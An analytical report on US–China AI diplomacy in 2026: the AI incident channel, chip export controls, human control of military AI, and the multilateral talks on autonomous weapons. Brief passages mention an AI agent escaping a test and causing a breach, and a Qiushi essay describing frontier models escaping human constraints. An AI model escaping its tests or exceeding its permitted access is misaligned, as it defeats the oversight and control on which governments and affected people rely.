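Donald Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. The White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), reported that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". They also agreed to set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. According to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists in Chinese technology policy, there was a proposal for an AI protocol but no finished agreement.

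One of those specialists, Lizzi Lee, traced some of the momentum to Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities. Chinese officials first suspected hype or a pretext for restricting their access, but then began to worry that American companies could keep such models from China while Chinese telecoms and logistics systems remained exposed to them. Lee thought this gave Beijing a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, crisis communication and the escalation of cyberattacks. In Beijing, the leaders did not formally extend their trade truce, and China was still holding up purchases of the Nvidia H200, an American AI chip.

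The proposal came up again in September. On Sunday the 20th, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. The truce, which had capped American tariffs on Chinese goods at about 20 per cent and was due to expire on 10 November, topped their agenda, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Washington also wanted more rare-earth magnets, which are used in cars and many other products. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the meeting as a trade consultation and mentions AI in one sentence at the end.

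Lonergan recounts that the American side proposed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said he wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". Trump and Xi approved a version of this during Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI agreement seventh. The agreement established a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November.

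The White House published almost the same clause in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), but used Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI. The White House also said both countries had agreed to use that name, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China kept writing "AI". The two clauses, quoted together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), set no limits on models, require no disclosure of tests and do not mention chips. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole, though some experts valued the working groups the summit created.

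Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. In a speech nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the meeting to advance the new dialogue, in which the two countries would share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

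After the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records no such agreement. It reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, without mentioning military use.

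| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Next exchange, as announced in September | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Human control, September | Not in the clause on AI | Xi and Trump's talks affirmed that humans must control AI |
| Human control, Shenzhen | An agreement about military decisions | A call by Xi about AI in general |
| Incident channel, Shenzhen | Bessent had described it before the summit | Not mentioned |
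| Chips, Shenzhen | Bessent: the H200 is still the best chip China may buy | Not mentioned |

Bessent also described the military understanding in more than one way. He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, which would include a drone's choice of target. He then said that no major military operation should begin without a human, a condition a general could satisfy by approving an attack and leaving the drones to choose every target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Until one of them publishes a text, Lima remains the firmer commitment, although it covers only nuclear weapons.

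The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither government appears to have announced a formal session of the new dialogue by 5 December. If officials met quietly, they have published no results. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which Trump says Xi will attend (RIA Novosti, *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the United States had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it largely as a setting for the two leaders to meet. Their known unfinished business is trade. They have yet to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and in September they extended the truce by only two months.

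### How the incident channel might work

The published agreement on the incident channel is one sentence long, so details of the channel's design must come from officials' remarks. Bessent has described a direct line for serious incidents and wants each government to be able to warn the other promptly about incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government has said who would staff the line, what would happen after an alert or which incidents would qualify.

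A warning line depends on the government whose model failed to make the first call. That makes sense when an AI agent escapes from a test, because the developer may know what happened before the victim does, as OpenAI did in the Medicare breach. The line is less useful to a government that notices strange activity on its networks and wants to ask whether a foreign model caused it, unless each side also promises to answer questions. Bessent's public remarks have been about alerts.

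After an American company reported a failure, officials in Washington would decide whether to pass the warning to China. Someone there would then have to get it to the ministry or company whose systems were at risk, quickly enough to be useful. The channel could have senior political backing but lack an engineer who understands the reports. The Treasury negotiated the channel but does not supervise AI laboratories or run America's cyber defences, so it would depend on other agencies to judge what a report meant. The vice premier's office would face a similar problem.

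The armed forces have a separate process. In September they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to Xinhua. A collision between an uncrewed vessel and a patrol boat would presumably fall under that process, and a commercial agent that broke into an electricity company would fall under the AI channel. An out-of-control military hacking agent could fall under either. Unless the two governments link these channels, each office might assume that the other was handling the incident.

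Keeping the civilian and military lines somewhat separate would still be useful. A company may report a failure more readily if it expects civilian officials to handle it, and a civilian warning is less likely to look like a threat. Armed forces may not want a trade official involved in an incident at sea. The governments could keep both lines and require each country's civilian and military offices to alert each other at once.

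The dialogue involves more sensitive information than an incident warning does, since methods for testing models before release can be commercial secrets. The governments could begin with general practices, such as how long to test a model and who should be able to stop its release. Sharing a detailed test of hacking ability would reveal more, because it might show which attacks a laboratory already thinks its models can carry out.

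### Separate terms, shared negotiators

The people who negotiated the September agreement discussed AI alongside tariffs and magnets, and presented the results together. But neither government's published text makes the channel conditional on a tariff cut or a shipment of chips, and China's list has separate entries for trade and AI.

This arrangement has practical advantages. Bessent and He had negotiated repeatedly since 2025 and could speak for their leaders. The trade talks also gave the two sides a regular place to discuss AI, which they had lacked after Geneva. Both governments had reasons to want a successful summit, and a hotline was an easy result to announce. There may have been an unwritten bargain, but the public evidence does not show that either side made a trade concession in exchange for the channel.

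Tying an emergency channel on AI to the trade truce also exposes it to failures in the trade talks. Suppose the truce came up for renewal every two months, and each renewal had a 90 per cent chance of success. If the channel lapsed whenever the truce did, it would have about a 53 per cent chance of surviving a year (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). The 90 per cent is invented, but the calculation shows why an emergency channel needs its own contacts and budget. If only trade negotiators can use it, a collapse in the trade talks could stop it even without a formal link.

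Disputes over Taiwan could also interrupt the AI risk talks. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruption to the relationship, and China has suspended military and arms control talks over Taiwan before. Keeping chips out of the AI talks would therefore protect them from only one of the disputes most likely to interrupt them. A clause keeping the channel open during disputes would help, though each government could still refuse to answer.

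The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen is some early evidence that risk talks can be kept separate from the dispute over chips. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days beforehand, yet the meeting went ahead and Xi asked for more coordination on AI safety. But this is a weak test, because China was hosting the wider summit and had other reasons to receive Trump. China also had little to suspend, since nobody has shown that the incident channel is working yet.

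### Chips, rented computing and Chinese models

Since October 2023 the main measure used in the American controls has been total processing performance. This is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. A chip that scores 4,800 or more generally needs a licence for sale to China. Nvidia's H20 can do about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 296 × 8 = 2,368. The H200 can do about 1,979 trillion, so it scores 15,832, nearly seven times as much.

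Washington has not applied these limits consistently. It stopped sales of even the H20 in April 2025, then said in July that it would allow them again. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia's newer and faster chips remained barred. Bessent confirmed after Shenzhen that the H200 was still the most advanced chip allowed, and said Trump had taken a "very firm line".

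Chinese companies have bought few of the chips. In DigiChina's forum, Lee explained that Beijing had slowed earlier purchases while officials argued over whether the chips would deepen dependence on the United States. Leading Chinese AI companies wanted them because domestic chips could not replace them for some work, but security officials would accept them only as a stopgap. Aidan Powers-Riggs pointed out that the chips would also tie China's AI industry more closely to supply chains running through Taiwan.

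The Commerce Department's measures of 16 November restricted both the sale of chips and Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres. An export rule that covers only shipments would still let Chinese companies rent computing power abroad without importing any hardware. But restricting such rentals puts part of the burden of the dispute on third countries, whose data centres must find out who their customers are and what those customers are doing.

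A month earlier, on 16 October, China's commerce ministry had proposed its own controls in a draft covering 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already made public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and other open-source exports would need only simplified licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

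These policies affect the risk talks in different ways. The effects below are partly inferences, since neither government explains its bargaining position in full.

| Policy | Trust | Bargaining power | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls | Strengthen China's belief that Washington wants to hold back its growth | Give Washington something to offer while Chinese alternatives are worse | Encourage Chinese companies to use and improve domestic chips |
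| H200 licences | Show that some trade is possible, but Washington can withdraw a licence | Bring little leverage if Beijing discourages purchases | Could keep Chinese developers tied to Nvidia's hardware and software |
| Limits on rented computing | May look like bad faith so close to a summit | Close a way around the controls, which makes a later licence worth more | Reduce Chinese use of foreign data centres |
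| China's draft AI controls | May reassure governments worried about misuse, or look like retaliation | Give Beijing restrictions that it could later ease | Could make foreign users of restricted models depend on Chinese licences |

If Chinese developers rely on the H200, Washington gains influence over them because it can stop future sales. Chinese officials can see this too, which gives them a reason not to buy. An offer of more chips may then win the United States less than its officials expect, even when Chinese companies badly need computing power. Bessent said China's own chip industry was probably many years behind. If he is right, the offer will keep some value, but that value will fall as Chinese chips improve.

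The limits on rented computing could also make Chinese AI work harder to observe. The operator of a foreign data centre may be able to see how much computing a Chinese customer uses, even without being able to read the customer's data. If that customer moves the work to China, American officials may know less about it. A government mainly concerned with keeping its lead might accept knowing less, but one trying to avoid surprises would have to weigh that loss against the extra time the restriction gained.

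Export controls can also hinder a safety exchange more directly. American engineers may need permission to share controlled technical information with foreign officials, and China's draft could make it similarly difficult to share unpublished information about restricted models. Published papers are a safer basis for cooperation, but they may appear too late to help in an emergency. Both governments could solve this with a narrow exemption for incident warnings.

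### What each government wants to protect

Trump summed up the American interest in September when he said, "Whoever wins AI wins" (quoted by Lonergan). When he approved the alert system that month, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

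This is compatible with the September agreement because the agreement requires little. Lonergan notes that the proposed dialogue and channel would neither restrain innovation nor change the balance of AI power. Trump's objection would apply to a duty to delay a model until it passed a joint test, if American developers had to wait and Chinese ones did not, or if each government doubted that the other was waiting.

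Bessent makes a similar distinction for military AI, telling CNBC that a rule against starting any major operation without a human has "nothing to do with competition". He is right that the United States can accept such a rule without selling China any chips or revealing its best models. Two rivals can both want to avoid a war that neither leader ordered, and each can apply the rule to its own forces.

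A rule about human involvement can still affect military competition. If one country lets machines respond to an attack in seconds while the other waits for an officer, the first may gain an advantage. The disadvantage of waiting is small when a person is deciding whether to begin a war and has hours to think. It is larger in missile defence or an air battle, where waiting could mean losing aircraft. The governments would have to specify which decisions the promise covered before anyone could judge how much of a disadvantage it would create.

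In the same interview, Bessent himself tied safety to competition, arguing that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. This gives Washington a safety reason to restrict China's computing power, but China is unlikely to see it as neutral. China can also make the same argument, since its officials worry that American models could attack Chinese networks.

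China's main complaint is that Washington uses security to justify containment. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Beijing opposed technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. In Geneva, it applied the same position to the United States. In Shenzhen, however, the published Chinese account of Xi's remarks put AI safety and economic matters in separate passages and did not mention chip controls. This separation makes cooperation easier, although Xi may have raised chips in private. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that large disagreements over AI chips and export controls remained.

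Lonergan observes that the Chinese leadership judges AI's dangers by the threat they pose to the regime and the Communist Party, as well as to international security. Beijing might therefore consider it a serious incident if a foreign model helped people organise protests or get around censorship. American officials would probably consider that ordinary speech and refuse to report it. The two governments could more easily agree to report physical damage, intrusions into essential services and models that operate outside their developers' control.

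Chinese concern about losing control of AI has also become more explicit. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance. It described signs that frontier models were already escaping human constraints, and raised the possibility that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

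The essay is good evidence that Party institutions now allow, and perhaps encourage, serious discussion of the danger, but weaker evidence of what China will give up to reduce it. Publishing an essay requires little sacrifice, and Beijing is also pursuing AI for growth and military strength. Lee describes this tension for AI agents, which Chinese officials want to control but also see as a chance to leap ahead. The United States faces much the same tension, so concern about loss of control gives the two governments something to discuss but does not settle how much either will slow down.

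### Whether chip controls should be negotiable

The United States has traded away some of its export controls, although American officials have often described them as national security matters that are not up for negotiation. After the United States said in July 2025 that it would allow H20 sales again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over Chinese magnets. Under the truce later that year, Washington suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklists to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, while China suspended new controls on rare earths. In both cases the United States wanted access to materials. It has not publicly offered to relax chip controls in return for a measure on AI risk.

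There is a good argument for keeping chips out of the talks when a measure requires as little of each side as the incident channel does. China gains from receiving warnings, so Washington should not have to offer it chips to take part. If such an offer brought agreement once, Beijing might withhold cooperation next time to obtain more. Washington also could not take the chips back if the bargain failed. A larger American lead might even give American developers more room to delay a dangerous model, though only if they chose to use the lead that way.

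*On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, argues that the most advanced AI will require millions of chips, and that export controls that keep China from acquiring them could give the United States and its allies a lasting lead. The prospect of such a lead is a reason to enforce the controls strictly, but it also raises the stakes as China sees them. A government that expects its rival to gain permanent dominance has less reason to reveal its own weaknesses or wait while the rival moves ahead.

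Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, took nearly the opposite view in May 2025, calling the controls a failure. He said they had encouraged Chinese competitors and cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from about 95 to 50 per cent. Both men had commercial interests, since Nvidia wanted to sell chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. The fall in Nvidia's share shows that it lost business, but not how much more slowly China would have developed its own chips without the controls.

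Paul Triolo, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, objects more to the cycle of restrictions than to any particular limit. He argues that each new control invites retaliation, which harms companies and allies without giving either government stable leverage. He thinks the response to Mythos should include guardrails, crisis channels and cooperation on defence, not only more export controls. He also thinks Washington should at least consider helping China use advanced AI to protect essential systems, because leaving a major country outside shared defences is also risky.

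That argument is strongest for narrow defensive help, such as fixing a flaw in widely used software. A repair in China can protect foreign companies that use Chinese networks, and American officials can provide it without sending advanced chips. The argument is harder to apply to a capable model, which attackers as well as defenders could use to find flaws. Triolo's case against escalation therefore does not by itself show that Washington should give China the computing power or models it now restricts.

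The administration does not seem entirely settled on chip restrictions. After espionage allegations connected with Nvidia, which China's foreign ministry called groundless, Bessent said that his department and Lutnick's differed over the restrictions. He later played down the differences and said that everyone would follow Trump's instructions. The differences matter to Chinese negotiators because one department may offer to relax restrictions while another is working to prevent it. AsiaOne reports that Bessent expected proper restrictions to be in place and approved of the limits on remote access.

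The two governments could make new controls more predictable without bargaining over whether each control should exist. For instance, they could promise not to introduce major restrictions in the days around a summit, or to give notice when a restriction would affect existing civilian services. But Chinese companies could use advance notice to stockpile chips before the rule took effect. American officials would probably refuse to give notice of restrictions aimed at smuggling or an urgent military threat.

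More demanding safety measures might eventually require a larger bargain. If Washington wanted China to declare its biggest training runs or admit inspectors to data centres, Beijing could reasonably ask for something in return for the loss of secrecy. Access to better chips would be an obvious request, and checks on how China used them might make it safer to grant. The incident channel does not need such an exchange, and keeping it separate would let the two countries warn each other while they continued to disagree about the terms of a larger deal.

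## Softening multilateral texts to keep military powers on board

The United States and China could leave chips off the agenda because only two governments had to agree. When 85 or 128 governments meet, they cannot set every dispute aside this way, so organisers more often try to keep the military powers involved by softening the text until those powers can accept it.

### How drafters soften a promise

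Suppose a draft reads, "Each state shall report any serious failure of an autonomous weapon within 24 hours." This commitment is hypothetical, but diplomats have made each of the following changes to real texts on AI.

The simplest way to soften a text is to replace "shall" with "should", which makes reporting voluntary. Governments keep their freedom of action and usually avoid needing parliamentary approval. If one fails to report, the others can criticise it but have no legal claim against it.

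Adding "where appropriate" to a commitment lets each government decide when it applies. Governments can have good reason to want this flexibility, since missile defence leaves far less time for human approval than planning an air raid does. American policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012. But unless states also agree on how to decide what is appropriate, nobody can show that a government should have reported a failure and didn't.

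An exemption for national security protects military secrets. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that governments at a February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, encouraged sharing information about how each oversees its military AI, but only "where consistent with national security". The exemption is most likely to cover the newest weapons, which worry rivals most. Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges a government that withholds something to demonstrate its compliance by other means, but a plain exemption does not.

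The promise would now read: "States should, where appropriate and consistent with national security, report serious failures of autonomous weapons." A government could endorse this sentence, report nothing for ten years and still claim to have kept its word. The 24-hour deadline is also gone, because it makes little sense for a voluntary report.

Organisers can also soften the procedure through open endorsement, publishing a finished text and letting governments add their names after the meeting. Foreign ministries get time to consult their armed forces, and undecided governments do not have to refuse in public. But the summit no longer serves as a deadline, and late endorsers cannot ask for stronger wording.

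Diplomats can start drafting a text before deciding whether it will be legally binding. This lets opponents of a treaty take part without conceding anything, while supporters can keep hoping for one. But a general phrase that works in a declaration may be too loose for a treaty, so the drafters may have to renegotiate each sentence once they settle the text's legal force.

### Three summits and an American declaration

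The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. All three summits have produced voluntary texts. The United States has also promoted its own, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The summit figures below come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, and from *A Coruña Declaration*, an undated list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

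| Occasion | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| US initiative, final version November 2023 | Political Declaration | More than 50 | Yes | No |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at first, later 45 | No | No |

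Under the Political Declaration, states pledge to check that new weapons are lawful, have senior officials oversee the riskiest systems, test systems throughout their lives, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. They also pledge to release "appropriate information" about how they do this. The United States gave up little, since most of these steps were already American policy. But the declaration did lead endorsing states to meet in Maryland in March 2024 to compare what they were doing, which is closer to a CBM than a list of principles is.

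At A Coruña, 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed the text on the last day. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and the Spanish list has 45. Leaving the text open for endorsement raised the total by more than a quarter but did not bring in the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel.

Delegates gave several reasons for the low initial number. Some told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that tension between the United States and its European allies had made governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text.

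Vaguer wording might have won over a government that disliked the concrete policies, but not one that was unsure how it would stand with Washington in a year. Support fell as the texts became more specific, which suggests a trade-off between detail and broad support, but relations between the major powers also worsened over the same period. RSIS also thinks the summit lost momentum because the organisers held it later than planned. Three meetings are too few to separate these causes.

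Drafters can also soften a text by leaving things out. The first version of the Political Declaration, from February 2023, included a promise of human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version omitted it. The Seoul text included it again, and the A Coruña text dropped it, although an expert commission linked to the summits had recommended a legally binding agreement on the subject.

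RSIS finds this omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want others to set conditions on their arsenals. None of them voted for a 2025 General Assembly resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Yet the United States and China had affirmed the principle of human control to each other in Lima, so they seem to object less to the principle than to other countries making it an obligation.

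The A Coruña text also left out the commission's proposals for a permanent dialogue forum and a network of experts to help with training. RSIS attributes this to the cost of running new institutions. A forum would have been a conventional CBM and need not have revealed military secrets, so states gave up one of the less sensitive measures proposed.

### What China and the middle powers wanted

China's official account of its part in the A Coruña summit does not explain why it refused to endorse the text. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, the head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, urged countries to abandon "the obsession with absolute military advantage" and keep weapons under human control. Li also promised China would maintain "policy transparency" and stay out of an AI arms race. These positions overlap with much of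 the text China declined to endorse.

Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*, suggested some reasons: China distrusted vague terms such as "responsible use", feared that the framework would entrench a Western lead, and needed room to develop its own military AI while it was catching up. These points are in some tension, since a vague text can hardly restrict Chinese weapons very much. But a government might reasonably fear that others would later decide what the vague words meant.

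According to Jin, the United States refused because it wanted to protect its technological lead and avoid transparency. This is a Chinese newspaper's interpretation of a rival's motives, but it fits Trump's statements about preserving American leadership. Jin also thought both governments saw the text as too incomplete to be worth endorsing. If so, softening it further would have made the problem worse.

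South Korea and Türkiye, which both export arms, did endorse the text. A voluntary declaration doesn't stop arms sales, and a promise to test weapons properly may even reassure customers. A treaty banning some kinds of autonomous drone, however, could close a market, which may help explain why Türkiye has asked for CBMs to come before any treaty. South Korea also has a diplomatic stake in the summits because it hosted one.

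India's position is more cautious. It did not endorse the A Coruña text, and in 2023 it voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, arguing that the subject belonged in the UN's specialist talks in Geneva. India has to plan for conflict with both China and Pakistan. Pakistan endorsed the A Coruña text and supports a treaty that could limit an area where India can outspend it. India would lose that advantage over Pakistan without gaining protection from China unless China accepted the same limits.

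### The fight over "negotiate" in Geneva

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons differ in aim from the summits, because many participating governments want legal limits on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Such limits would be arms control, so the failure to start treaty negotiations in November 2026 does not mean that CBMs failed. However, supporters of a treaty worry that military powers will offer voluntary measures such as CBMs as a substitute.

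The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its five protocols, or added agreements, each cover one type of weapon. States adopted the most recent, on explosives left behind after wars, in 2003.

The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), this tends to limit agreements to what even the most reluctant parties will accept. A government that dislikes a proposal can also stay silent if it expects Russia to object, which makes it hard to tell how much opposition there is.

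The General Assembly, by contrast, works by majority vote. On 29 October 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to start negotiations on an "instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

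Soft wording probably helped to produce such a large majority, since an "instrument" need not be a treaty. Counts of support for binding rules are lower. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist, a legal news service.

Two proposals for a treaty already existed. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 30 days spread over 2027 and 2028.

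Russia first sought to limit observers' speaking rights at CCW meetings, where the European Union, an observer, has often condemned Russia's war against Ukraine. Russia wanted all observers to speak only at the end of the day, and their session to be stopped if any state complained that they were being political. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that two smaller CCW meetings had ended the week before without adopting their agendas because of this dispute. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reports that Russia also blocked the main conference's agenda on 16 November.

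Delegates still discussed a mandate, partly in private. The table uses the wording reported in Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| Stage | Wording under discussion | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 | |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Both the task and the legal form were open again |
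| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" to codify existing law and develop further rules "where appropriate" | New rules became optional |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements | The promise of a protocol disappeared |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The instrument's legal force was undecided |
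| By 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions | Russia's remaining objections were met |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. To "elaborate" an instrument still means drafting one, so the meetings may be similar under either word, but governments that agree to negotiate a protocol accept that they are trying to make law. Under the final mandate, an expert group will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

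Løvold argues that this gives Russia and the United States a veto over any binding rules, but the consensus rule already allowed either of them to reject a finished protocol. Treaty supporters lost an agreed goal, which would have made it harder for opponents to spend two years arguing about whether new law was needed. They kept a deadline, although Russia and the United States had preferred open-ended discussions. A diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) similarly said that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate".

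### Where the governments stood

Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. It also cited a 2024 paper in which it had asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests. The United States favoured voluntary norms over a treaty, but it did not support Russia on everything and had objected to the restrictions on observers. Israel joined both in opposing binding rules.

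Most other participants thought the existing laws of war were not designed for machines that choose targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which watches over the Geneva Conventions, regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate and repeated its call for binding rules. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks.

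China was not among the five states that voted against the October resolution. It has said since 2018 that it could support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them narrowly. In a 2022 paper, it listed five features of an unacceptable weapon, including that nobody could stop it once launched and that it could learn in ways its makers did not expect. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. A ban based on this definition would therefore require China to give up little, and it could still build drones that choose targets if a person could switch them off.

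Ukraine did not vote against the resolution either, and it endorsed the voluntary text from A Coruña. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) lists Ukraine among the states that took part in the debate over the mandate. The debate came during a war in which both armies depend on drones, and Ukraine has reasons both to use autonomous weapons and to want them restricted. A drone that can finish its attack alone is useful when Russian jamming cuts the radio link, but Russian drones with the same ability put Ukrainian civilians at risk. A treaty that Russia refused to join would restrict Ukraine's weapons without protecting those civilians.

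CCW members choose which protocols to accept, so Russia and the United States could have let others adopt a protocol without joining it themselves. Their opposition suggests that they expected a protocol to affect them anyway. Other countries might have used it to judge Russian and American weapons, and allies that joined might have been unable to buy those weapons or use them in joint operations.

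### UN resolutions, Guterres's call and the Paris Call

In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in general by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed and 5 abstentions. A second resolution, in 2025, called for three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both resolutions, RSIS rejects the suggestion that the UN process competes with the REAIM summits. Even when a majority passes such a resolution over the objections of military powers, it cannot make them change their weapons.

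Secretary-General António Guterres called for something stronger on 23 November 2026, two days after the Geneva conference ended. He urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The conference had just missed his earlier deadline of 2026 for starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the new deadline.

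Two days later, a vote in another General Assembly committee showed how difficult that may be. The committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Fewer than half of the participating states supported it. Both the United States and the European Union objected, so resistance to a larger UN role extends beyond governments that oppose rules on AI.

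France instead brought together a small group of governments and companies. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Their participation was a practical advantage because companies hold much of the information a government would need for an incident report.

The signatories of the Paris Call promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. A company that accepted strict testing could therefore have fallen behind competitors that hadn't accepted it, which may be why even a group this small agreed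 to soft terms.

### Broad texts or stronger ones

The best argument for a broad text is that it keeps rivals in the same process. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), negotiators in Geneva said their compromise was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still work. An expert group that includes Russia and the United States can at least find out which rules they might accept. But the states that want the weakest text have the most influence over the wording, and those that want a stronger one may spend years making concessions without gaining a commitment.

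Supporters of a stronger text often point to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. Governments negotiated both outside the CCW, without giving the major military powers a veto. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, has urged Norway and others to prepare a similar process for autonomous weapons.

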